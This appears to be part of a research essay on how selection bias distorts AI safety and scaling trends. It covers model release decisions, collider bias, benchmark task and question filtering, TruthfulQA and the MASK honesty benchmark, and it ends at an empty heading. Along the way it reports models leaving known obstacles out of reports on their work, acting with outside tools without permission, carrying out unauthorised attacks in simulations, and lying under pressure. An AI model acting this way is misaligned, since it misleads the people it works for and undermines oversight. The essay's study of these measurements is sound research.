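If later generations are larger, outsiders would see safety rise steadily with size. They could see this rise even if average safety across all models, released or not, were falling. If that average fell to −0.5 in the second generation and −1 in the third, the released models would still average 0.29, 0.64 and 1.37 in the three generations. The decline would be visible only in the share of models released, which would fall from 84% to 31% to 2%. Developers rarely publish how many candidate models they reject, and without that information even Heckman's correction, a standard statistical remedy for selection, is hard to apply.

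However, a developer usually keeps a model that fails a safety test, and can retrain it until it passes. The released models then really are safer, and a regulator or customer can rely on the improvement. A scientist still cannot use the trend to learn how scale affects safety, because the developer did more safety work on the later models. Scaling up the first generation's training method without extra safety work might produce no improvement.

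Improvement from retraining is also more convincing than improvement from selection when the test is noisy. Suppose measurement error makes up half the variance in the safety scores, and the developer picks the models that score above the bar. Because some of them passed by luck, the three released generations in the table would average 0.14, 0.40 and 0.76 on a fresh test of the same kind, half their original scores. Improvement from retraining need not shrink this way, unless the developer trained the model to do well on that particular test.

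### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than the company's earlier models at completing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

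This is a clear case of selection on the outcome. The model was more capable than its predecessor but did worse on safety tests, so leaving it out removes a point from the part of the chart where a decline would appear. No scores for the model appear to be public, so the point's distance from the others is unknown. OpenAI normally describes its safety tests in a system card. The updates listed on its *Deployment safety* page include an addendum for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but nothing for GPT-6.1 Astra.

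OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its system card, as summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A chart of the released models would therefore show little change on most of the tests and a decline in how often the models disclose known obstacles. Adding the shelved model would probably show a dip between the two releases, at least on the tests of deception and of acting without permission.

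Retraining may explain part of the difference between the shelved model and the released one. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI planned to keep building on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model while it worked on the failings. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base model, OpenAI repaired a failed model rather than training another that happened to turn out better.

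A separate test of how GPT-6.2 Astra handles biological risks provides better evidence of a repair. Before launch, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions, including one with the external biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, a failure SecureBio had not seen in comparable versions of earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have encountered the problem. But a chart of final versions would show a perfect score and no sign of the earlier failure.

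OpenAI also seems to have raised its bar during 2026. After a security incident that summer involving the AI company Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". If released models now get safer, outsiders would have trouble telling how much is due to better training and how much to stricter thresholds, because both changed at once. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it, so even a researcher with access to every model in internal use may be looking at a filtered set.

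Safety can still appear to decline among released models. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Selection is less likely to explain a decline like this, because a safety filter usually hides declines. The trend could still be false if OpenAI had lowered its safety standards for release, but its public account suggests that it raised them.

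### Unpublished versions and retired models

Developers can also select among versions of the same model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

Even when all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high, because every score contains some chance error. With three versions, the best score is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true value. With ten it is 1.54 standard errors above, and with 27 about 2.0. If companies with larger models also test more versions, scores will rise with size even if size has no effect. When the versions differ in quality, picking the best one also brings a real improvement, and readers cannot separate that improvement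 from chance error using a single published score.

Chatbot Arena measures what users prefer, so these findings are not direct evidence about safety scores. But a company that tests ten versions for honesty and publishes only the best result would create the same bias.

Selection can also affect the capability axis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that companies can quickly raise scores by re-running tests under different conditions, and that the system card did not always explain properly how OpenAI had run the tests. A model with more effort settings has more chances at a high score. If a researcher plots the maximum capability score against a safety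 score from a single setting, the two scores may come from different conditions.

Old models also become unavailable. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Developers also withdraw models from their own services, so researchers can run new safety tests on old models that anyone can download, but not on closed models that the developer has switched off.

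Withdrawn models can make safety appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose open models scored 40 and closed models 60 in 2023, and each group's score was unchanged in 2026. A researcher who runs the tests today, after the closed models from 2023 have been withdrawn, gets an average of 40 for 2023 and 50 for 2026. The ten-point gain comes entirely from the missing closed models. If the withdrawn models had been the less safe ones, their absence would instead hide progress. Scores recorded at the time can fill the gap only if they come from the same test.

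### When capability and safety both affect release

So far, release has depended mainly on safety. If it also depends on capability, collider bias can create a false relationship between the two. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described the medical version in 1946. Two diseases unrelated in the general population can appear related among hospital patients, because either disease can put a person in hospital. A patient without the first disease must be there for another reason, which may be the second disease.

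Suppose that models' capability and safety scores are unrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a developer releases a model only if its two scores add up to more than 0. A released model that scores low on one must then score high on the other. Among released models, capability and safety have a correlation of about −0.47, so a researcher who saw only those models would conclude that developers give up safety to gain capability.

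The result follows from looking at the sum and the difference of the two scores, which are unrelated to each other. The release rule cuts the variance of the sum to 36% of its old size and leaves the variance of the difference alone. If v is the share of the sum's variance that remains, the correlation between capability and safety becomes

(v − 1) / (v + 1) = −0.637 / 1.363 ≈ −0.47

A looser rule that rejects only the lowest-scoring 16% of models gives a correlation of −0.23, and a stricter rule that accepts only the top 16% gives −0.67. The original rule would make a true correlation of +0.47 look like zero.

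The direction of the bias depends on how the developer weighs the two traits. If a model has to meet separate minimum scores for capability and safety, unrelated traits stay unrelated among the released models. If the developer requires more safety from more capable models, the false correlation is positive. For example, requiring the safety score to exceed the capability score gives a correlation of +0.47.

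OpenAI's decisions in 2026 suggest that it used either a separate safety bar or one that rises with capability, rather than simply trading safety for capability. It rejected GPT-6.1 Astra despite the model's extra capability. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a threshold for AI self-improvement that none of OpenAI's earlier released models had reached, and the company applied what its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, calls "our strongest safeguards yet". Negative collider bias may be more likely when outsiders choose which models to test, because they may skip a weak model unless its developer advertises it as unusually safe.

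### Training choices and algorithmic progress

Developers may choose how large to make a model after seeing how well their methods work, which can bias a trend even if they release every model they train. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes this problem for algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better training methods rather than more data or computing power.

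Whitfill examines *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how quickly methods were improving from the prediction errors, sizes and dates of many language models. Its equations treat all developers in a given year as equally good. In reality some have better methods than others, and Whitfill adds a term for this. In a simplified version that ignores the number of parameters, the equation becomes

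ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here L is the prediction error, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year, and B and Y₀ are constants. The coefficient β measures how much the error falls with more data, and β_year measures how much it falls over time. The new term, ε, is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. The rate of progress is β_year/β.

Researchers cannot observe ε, so they leave it out when they fit the equation. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fitted effect of data includes some of the gain from their methods. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the estimated rate of progress is too high, provided the relationship between methods and data use is not extremely strong.

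Either pattern is plausible. A company that is good at handling large datasets may also be good at designing algorithms, but one that already leads because of its methods may not need to pay for more data. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is larger.

One comparison suggests that the 2024 study overestimated progress. The study estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the gap means the study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the experiments and the study could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

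Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of developers' methods and the amount of data they used was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend heavily on how much developers' methods are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

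Safety trends could have the same problem. OpenAI held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until it had set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. If developers generally improve their safety methods before their largest runs, gains from those methods will look like effects of size. If competition pushes them to scale up before the methods are ready, the resulting safety problems may be wrongly attributed to size. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign computing power or algorithms at random, which would break the link between a developer's methods and the scale it chooses.

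## Choosing tasks and questions by how models perform on them

Researchers often choose what to test models on based on how models perform. They drop tasks that are too hard for small models or that show no steady improvement, and some build tests out of questions that a strong model got wrong. These filters can make a test cheaper to run or more informative, but the test's contents then depend on the same kind of scores that make up the trend.

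### Tasks on which small models beat chance

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict a large model's performance from experiments on small ones. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main results use only 17 of the 46 tasks in a public suite. To measure "signal, not noise", they kept the tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points or more above random guessing.

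The method has two steps. The researchers predicted a model's error at predicting text, L, from its training compute. They then used L to predict its average error rate on the tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. If k and γ are positive, the error rate can only fall as L falls, so the curve cannot describe a task on which better language models do worse.

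For models with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted average was within 3% of the true error rate on all three training datasets, and within 0.05% on one of them. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, they were off by 26% to 82%. An average can be easier to predict than its parts because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The filter removes tasks on which performance improves late, and many on which it gets worse. In the invented example below, chance is 25%.

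| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves early | 40 | 55 | 70 | Yes |
| Improves late | 25 | 25 | 65 | No |
| Falls, then rises | 25 | 15 | 45 | No |
| Falls | 25 | 20 | 10 | No |
| **Average of all four** | **28.8** | **28.8** | **47.5** | |

The average of all four tasks stays level and then rises by almost 19 points. A researcher who applies the filter sees only the first task, which improves by 15 points at each step. The filter would still keep some tasks on which larger models do worse, such as one where the small model scores 45 and the large one 30, because the small model is well above chance. But it would probably exclude several tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, if the smallest models answer them at random.

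Gadre and colleagues tested how much their filter mattered by varying its threshold. With all 46 tasks included, the prediction for the average was still within 3%. It stayed within 10% as they raised the threshold to 35 points above chance, and became unreliable at 40, when very few tasks were left. Their claim about predicting averages therefore doesn't depend on the 10-point rule. But the test doesn't show that the excluded tasks improve with scale, because tasks that stay near chance barely move the average and so make it easier to predict.

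Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used the same data to sort the 46 tasks by the shape of their curves. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and closely followed a straight line after a standard transformation of L. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader might classify a few tasks differently.

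The 18 smooth tasks do not include all 17 tasks that passed the filter. CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, passed, but its scores change direction as models improve. Lourie and colleagues found a clean upward trend on the same task in DataDecide, another public collection of models. The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first collection but none in DataDecide. The researchers attributed this to range restriction, meaning that the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of L.

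The two papers are compatible because one predicts an average and the other looks at single tasks, which Gadre and colleagues had already warned were harder to predict. The second result is more relevant to safety researchers, who usually care about a particular property.

Tasks with few questions can also pass the filter by luck. There were 24 models with 154 million parameters, and only one had to reach the threshold. On a two-option task with 100 questions, a model that guesses has about a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more. If all 24 guessed independently, at least one would do so about half the time. With 1,000 questions, this would almost never happen. When a task passes this way, the lucky small model's score is too high, so a trend that includes that score looks flatter than it should.

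### The coding problems left out of a GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI filtered individual questions when it predicted how well GPT-4 would write code. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) compares in difficulty to simple software interview questions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the total, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

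OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates are hard to estimate, the fit used only problems that every model, including the smallest, could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group of problems and almost as good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

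OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, so it could not have picked the groups to suit the result. But a sudden new ability would be most visible on problems that small models never solve. OpenAI hypothesised that the same relationship holds for every problem in the set, and this experiment could not test that for the problems it left out.

### Tasks whose scores already rise

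Some researchers choose tasks directly for their trend. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) did so openly as a sensitivity check. It compared new model designs with a standard one on 22 tasks, and also reported results for a subset of 17. The subset included a task only if, among eight standard models, the one with the most training scored at least 2 points above chance and the rank correlation between amount of training and accuracy was at least 0.50.

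The rank correlation was Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in which the model with more training scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. Eight models make 28 pairs, so without ties a correlation of 0.50 means that 21 pairs are in the expected order and 7 are reversed. A task with no real trend would pass this part of the test by chance about 5% of the time.

Five tasks failed, including CommonsenseQA, which had a correlation of exactly zero. On BoolQ, the model with the most training scored 4.6 points below chance. A computer science task narrowly missed the cut-off, with a correlation that rounds to 0.50. All three had passed the above-chance filter in the 2024 study, so the two filters can give different results even for well-known tasks.

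Choosing tasks because they show a steep trend exaggerates the trend, because of regression toward the mean. A measured trend is partly real and partly due to chance. The tasks with the steepest measured trends tend to be ones where chance made the trend look steeper, and that extra steepness does not carry over to new measurements.

If the true slopes and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a task's true slope is

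average slope + [V / (V + E)] × (measured slope − average slope)

where V is the variance of the true slopes across tasks and E is the variance due to measurement error. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks whose true slopes average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points as well, so V and E are equal. The ten tasks with the steepest upward slopes will appear to improve by about 5 points per tenfold increase. Measured again on new models, they will improve by about 2.5.

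The same thing happens with declines. Scores on the ten worst tasks will appear to fall by about 5 points, but will fall by about 2.5 when the tasks are retested. If none of the tasks had a real trend, scores on the ten worst would still appear to fall by about 3.5 points, and the decline would vanish on retesting. It therefore mattered that the Inverse Scaling Prize organisers reran the tasks on models from other companies.

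Regression toward the mean might also explain why GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest coding problems. OpenAI sorted the problems by smaller models' performance, so the easiest group would include some on which those models had been lucky. A prediction based on the same scores would then be too high.

Chen and colleagues limited the distortion in two ways. They reported the full suite alongside the subset, and they chose the tasks using only the standard models, so any luck in the selection favours the standard design over the new designs the paper recommends. The filter still raises the scores. In their forecasts, a model's score on the full suite was about 0.87 times its score on the 17 tasks. After that conversion, they predicted a full-suite score of 0.384 for a new model trained with eight times as much compute as the largest model in their fits, and it scored 0.387.

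### Questions that a strong model gets wrong

Adversarial filtering means building a test from questions that a chosen model answers wrongly. It saves researchers from spending time on easy questions, but it lowers the chosen model's score more than any other model's.

Suppose a small model and a large model answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 400, only the large model is right on 300, only the small one is right on 100, and neither is right on 200. The table shows how their scores change when a researcher keeps only some of the questions.

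| Questions kept | Number | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Those the large model missed | 300 | 33% | 0% |
| Those the small model missed | 500 | 0% | 60% |
| Those at least one model missed | 600 | 17% | 50% |

Keeping the large model's mistakes turns a 20-point lead into a 33-point deficit. The models and their answers are the same in every row.

Other models lose points as well, depending on how many mistakes they share with the target. If a model is right on a share a of all the questions, the target is right on a share t, and both are right on a share c, the model's score after filtering is

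(a − c) / (1 − t)

The small model's score after filtering is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.7), or 33%. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 35% of the questions, and the small model would still score 50% after filtering. Models with similar training data are likely to share more mistakes, so filtering questions based on one large model's answers can also lower the scores of large models that weren't used in the filtering.

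*See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) built a test set from the 1,010 questions, out of 1,835, that human graders judged GPT-4 to have failed. GPT-4 scores 0% on this set by construction, while Llama 2, a much weaker model, scored 1.8%. In a second measurement, apparently graded by GPT-4 itself, GPT-4 scored 7.5%. None of these figures is useful for ranking the two models. The paper mainly tested whether extra training improved Llama 2, whose score rose to about 5%. The filter distorts that comparison less, because the questions were not chosen by how either version of Llama 2 performed.

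Keeping the questions that models get wrong also keeps faulty ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset does not contain. On another, every model chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key. In a third, a typing error had corrupted the option marked correct. No clinician checked the questions, so the researchers call them candidates for review rather than confirmed errors.

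Faulty questions alone can create a false decline. If the answer key to a four-option question is wrong, a weak model that guesses will match the key a quarter of the time, while a strong model that knows the true answer never will. In the example of 1,000 questions, 20 faulty ones would make up 2% of the full set, but almost 7% of the filtered set if the large model missed them all.

### How much the filter affected TruthfulQA

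TruthfulQA's 2021 result, that larger models were generally less truthful, could be this kind of artifact. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them several times on the largest GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. The 437 remaining questions included those that GPT-3 got right only some of the time, so the filter was milder than the one in the worked example. Lin and colleagues then used what they had learned to write 380 more questions, which they did not test on the model.

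The paper reports average truth scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones, and the filtered scores can be calculated from these by subtraction. The table shows the scores for the smallest and largest model in each family, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model family | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.8 → 14.4 | 37.8 → 28.4 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 38.6 → 23.8 | 38.4 → 28.7 |
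| GPT-2 | 29.9 → 28.9 | 32.9 → 29.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 39.5 → 39.6 | 42.3 → 37.5 |

On the unfiltered questions, the largest model scored lower than the smallest in all four families, so the filter did not create the decline. For GPT-3 the fall was 9.4 points, nearly three times its standard error.

The filter probably made GPT-3's decline look steeper and more regular. From the smallest model to the largest, scores were 37.8, 31.6, 25.8 and 28.4 on the unfiltered questions, and 28.8, 30.3, 21.7 and 14.4 on the filtered questions. Between the two largest models, the score fell by about 7 points on the filtered questions and rose by nearly 3 on the unfiltered ones, although chance could explain a rise that small.

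Lin and colleagues argued that the questions had not just picked out quirks of the target model, because scores declined similarly in GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models built to resemble GPT-3. This is reasonable, but the evidence is not independent of the filter. GPT-Neo/J's scores fell by 14.8 points on the filtered questions and 9.7 on the unfiltered ones, almost the same pattern as GPT-3's. We would expect a larger fall on the filtered questions if the two families shared many mistakes, though the difference between the two falls is only about one standard error. The decline on the unfiltered questions is therefore better evidence.

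Two more experiments tested whether odd wording had caused the larger models' mistakes. In the first, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on these control questions in every family. This suggests that the format was not the problem, but it provides little evidence about the filter's effect, because the edited questions had not passed through the filter. The large models would have regained their usual advantage even if their original mistakes had been flukes.

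In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning. If the filter had mostly caught accidental slips by GPT-3, the largest model's score should have recovered on the new wording. Its score changed little, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than smaller ones, so the mistakes seem to come from the misconceptions.

The scoring rule affected the trend more than the filter did. It gives full marks for truthfulness to "I have no comment", which the standard prompt included as a sample answer, and to empty statements such as "You smash a mirror" in reply to a question about what happens if you smash one. True but uninformative answers made up 22.8% of the smallest GPT-3's answers and 2.2% of the largest one's. That 20.6-point drop is larger than the overall 16.6-point drop in truthfulness.

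In all four model families, including GPT-3, the largest model gave a higher share of answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. The share rose from 10.3% to 18.2% in GPT-Neo/J and from 8.0% to 19.1% in UnifiedQA. But the larger models also stated more falsehoods, which users might believe. In GPT-3, the share of answers that graders marked false rose from 63.0% to 79.6%.

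### Why the trend later reversed

With the multiple-choice version of the test, Ren and colleagues found a rising trend in both newer chat models and newer base models. None of the 2021 models had done significantly better than random guessing on that version.

The newer models may cover a wider range of ability. If truthfulness falls with ability and then rises, the 2021 models could have been on the falling part of the curve. DeepMind's Gopher fits this explanation, since its multiple-choice scores turned upward at the largest size, as Lin and colleagues reported in the appendix on newer models. But each of the newer families had only three sizes, and the improvement was very slow. On a straight-line projection, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, would need 10²⁰ parameters to reach 48%, compared with 95% for people.

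A wider range of sizes cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 70B Instruct, one of the strongest models in the 2024 set, has well under half as many parameters as the largest GPT-3. The range would have to be wider in ability, which depends on how developers trained the models.

Changes in training are the explanation with the most direct support. Anthropic's model improved at the largest sizes only with extra training for honesty and helpfulness. The correlation among base models shows that a rising trend does not require chat training, but developers also changed the text that base models learn from. For instance, DeepMind filtered Gopher's training data more heavily for scientific sources. A larger model imitates its training text more closely, so text with fewer misconceptions could turn a falling trend into a rising one.

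Later models may also have been trained on the test, because its questions and reference answers have been online since 2021. If larger models memorise more of their training data, this alone could make scores rise with model size. The correlations cannot distinguish memorised answers from better knowledge, but testing the models on new questions about different misconceptions could.

The original filter may have contributed too. It selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so its effect should fade for models that make different mistakes. If so, newer models should have gained more on the 437 filtered questions than on the 380 unfiltered ones. Scoring the two groups separately would easily test this.

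Changes in training are the best-supported explanation, though greater ability could easily have contributed too. Exposure to the test is possible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Questions that at least one model has failed

Researchers can also keep every question that at least one of several models got wrong. If the models make some different mistakes, none of them has to score zero.

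This kind of filter distorts results less than one aimed at the strongest model. In the example of 1,000 questions, keeping those that at least one model missed removed only the questions both models got right, so the large model still had 200 more correct answers than the small one. Because fewer questions remained, that lead grew from 20 to 33 percentage points, which would make a scaling trend look steeper.

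Keeping only the questions that at least one of a group of models missed biases the comparison against those models. The filter keeps all of their mistakes but drops some questions that a new model would have missed. Suppose an old and a new model would each miss 100 of 1,000 questions. A researcher keeps the 500 questions that the old model or others of its time missed, and these include only 80 of the new model's mistakes. The old model then scores 80% and the new one 84%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. If newer models are also larger, this creates a false trend of improvement with size. The bias is smaller if researchers rewrite the failed questions instead of reusing them, since a model may not repeat its mistake on a new version.

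Scores on a test built this way are also a poor guide to how often models fail in general, or to which mistakes they usually make, because the researchers looked for failures on purpose. If most of the collected failures involved reading images, most of the wrong answers on the test probably will too, even if such mistakes are rare in ordinary use. A small gap between the best models, such as one point, could also easily be luck, because a score of about 97% on 500 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points.

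## Honesty and safety scores that count only some answers

Researchers can give two models the same questions and still score them on different ones. A test for lying needs a model that holds a belief it could contradict, and a test of safe conduct needs a model that can do the unsafe thing. If a model has no stable belief, gives an unusable answer or can't find the right button, researchers have to decide how to treat the case. If they count it as safe, weak models look safe. If they drop it, they get a conditional score, which covers only the answers that meet some condition, so each model is scored on its own selection of questions.

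Either choice can create a false trend. Suppose a test covers 500 well-known facts and 500 obscure ones. Under pressure, models of every size lie about 30% of the well-known facts and 60% of the obscure facts on which they have a belief.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts it has a belief about | 250 | 450 |
| Obscure facts it has a belief about | 50 | 350 |
| Lies | 105 | 345 |
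| Honesty if missing beliefs count as honest | 89.5% | 65.5% |
| Honesty if researchers drop missing beliefs | 65.0% | 56.9% |

The large model looks 24 points less honest by one rule and 8 points less honest by the other, although the two models behave identically on each kind of fact. The 8-point gap remains because the small model's beliefs are mostly about well-known facts, and both models in this example lie less about those.

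In general,

share of all questions with a lie = share that qualify × share of qualifying questions with a lie

A raw lie rate rises if either factor rises. A conditional score measures only the second factor, but the set of questions it counts differs from model to model.

### How MASK tests for lies

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on *Safetywashing*, argued that tests like TruthfulQA mostly measure whether a model knows the facts. They designed a test to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020.

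For each example, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact. It might ask for a press statement that would read better with a false figure, or for the rest of a draft that already contains a falsehood. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers count them as the model's belief, and if the answers conflict, they label the example "no belief". One group of examples skips this step because the prompt supplies the facts.

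Another language model reads each response and extracts the value it asserts. A program then compares the statement made under pressure with the tested model's belief. A mismatch counts as a lie, and a response that avoids the issue counts as an evasion. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the automated labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

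The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied. Evasions and missing beliefs therefore count the same as honest answers. Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score of the 32 models in the paper's full results because it lied on only 13.1% of the examples. But it also had the lowest rate of explicitly honest answers, at 13.9%. On the other 73% of examples, it evaded or had no belief.

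Across 27 models, the honesty score had a Spearman correlation of −0.60 with training compute, while accuracy, the share of examples on which the model's belief is true, had a correlation of +0.87. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because a missing belief lowers a model's accuracy and raises its honesty score. As a model grows and acquires beliefs, its accuracy can rise and its honesty score fall without any change in its tendency to lie when it has a belief.

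Ren and colleagues tested for this problem and confirmed that larger models pass the belief checks more often. When they removed the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and compute stayed negative but weakened.

They also tried a stricter measure, which runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if it lies once. The correlation was weaker on this measure too, and it disappeared when they also removed the missing beliefs. They concluded that larger models, when honest, are more consistently honest.

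The ten-run measure raises the lie rates of erratic models the most. A model with a 10% chance of lying on each run has a 65% chance of lying at least once in ten. Qwen2.5 0.5B's lie rate rose from 15.4% on one run to 41.1% on ten, while Qwen2.5 72B's rose from 49.2% to 61.9%. Some of the small model's extra lies may be accidental, since a model that answers erratically will sometimes contradict itself without any intent to deceive.

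### Recalculating the trend

The paper's full results include each model's rates of lies and explicitly honest answers, so readers can calculate other scores. The last column below divides lies by lies plus honest answers. This differs from the researchers' own correction because it drops evasions as well as missing beliefs. An evasion may be a deliberate way to avoid lying, so dropping it can be unfair to a cautious model.

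| Model | Lies | Honest answers | Neither | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 25.7% | 47.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.8% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.7% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
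| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5% | 21.8% | 54.7% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 18.8% | 57.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |

In Qwen2.5, the lie rate more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the share in the last column rises only from 49% to 68%. Most of the increase in the lie rate comes from the larger model more often giving a clear answer that either contradicts or matches a belief. If the 72B model had kept the smallest model's 49% share, its lie rate would still have risen to about 36%, which accounts for 20 points of the 34-point increase.

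Spearman correlation doesn't reveal the difference. It is 0.96 between size and either measure, because both put the seven models in the same order.

The remaining rise is about seven standard errors, too large to come from chance in the choice of questions. Under pressure, the smallest Qwen and Llama models contradict their beliefs about half the time, as a model answering yes-or-no questions at random would, so their contradictions may be random answers rather than lies.

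The trend among the larger Qwen2.5 models is more convincing, because a change in which examples count can't explain much of it. From 7B to 72B, the "neither" share fell by only 4.5 points, while lies rose by 10.2 points and honest answers fell by 5.7.

Llama 3 shows no such steady pattern. Its lie rate climbs from 13.1% at 1B to 43.5% at 70B, then drops to 28.0% at 405B. A study that stopped at 70B would report that lying increases with size, while one that compared only the two largest models would report that it decreases. The 405B model is nearly as accurate as the 70B model (72.1% and 73.8%), so it probably evaded more questions rather than lacking beliefs about them. In the last column, the drop from 70B to 405B is only about 5 points.

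An older family, Qwen1.5, follows the same pattern. Its lie rate rises from 35.1% at 7B to 47.8% at 72B, then falls to 35.6% at 110B. The share in the last column would be 56% at both 7B and 110B. Results from two large models make the upward trend doubtful beyond 70 billion parameters, but they don't establish that lying declines there, especially as developers may have trained the models differently.

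The researchers' choice of prompts could also have affected the trend. In one filtering step, they excluded or rewrote prompts that did not get a deceptive response from an AI model. If that model was large, this adversarial filtering would raise the lie rates of large models more than those of small ones.

The paper's main claim holds up, since accuracy clearly improves with compute and none of the four versions of the analysis shows honesty improving. The stronger claim, that larger models are less honest, is well supported within Qwen2.5, but elsewhere it depends on the scoring rule and which model sizes are included.

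### Phone agents that fail to act

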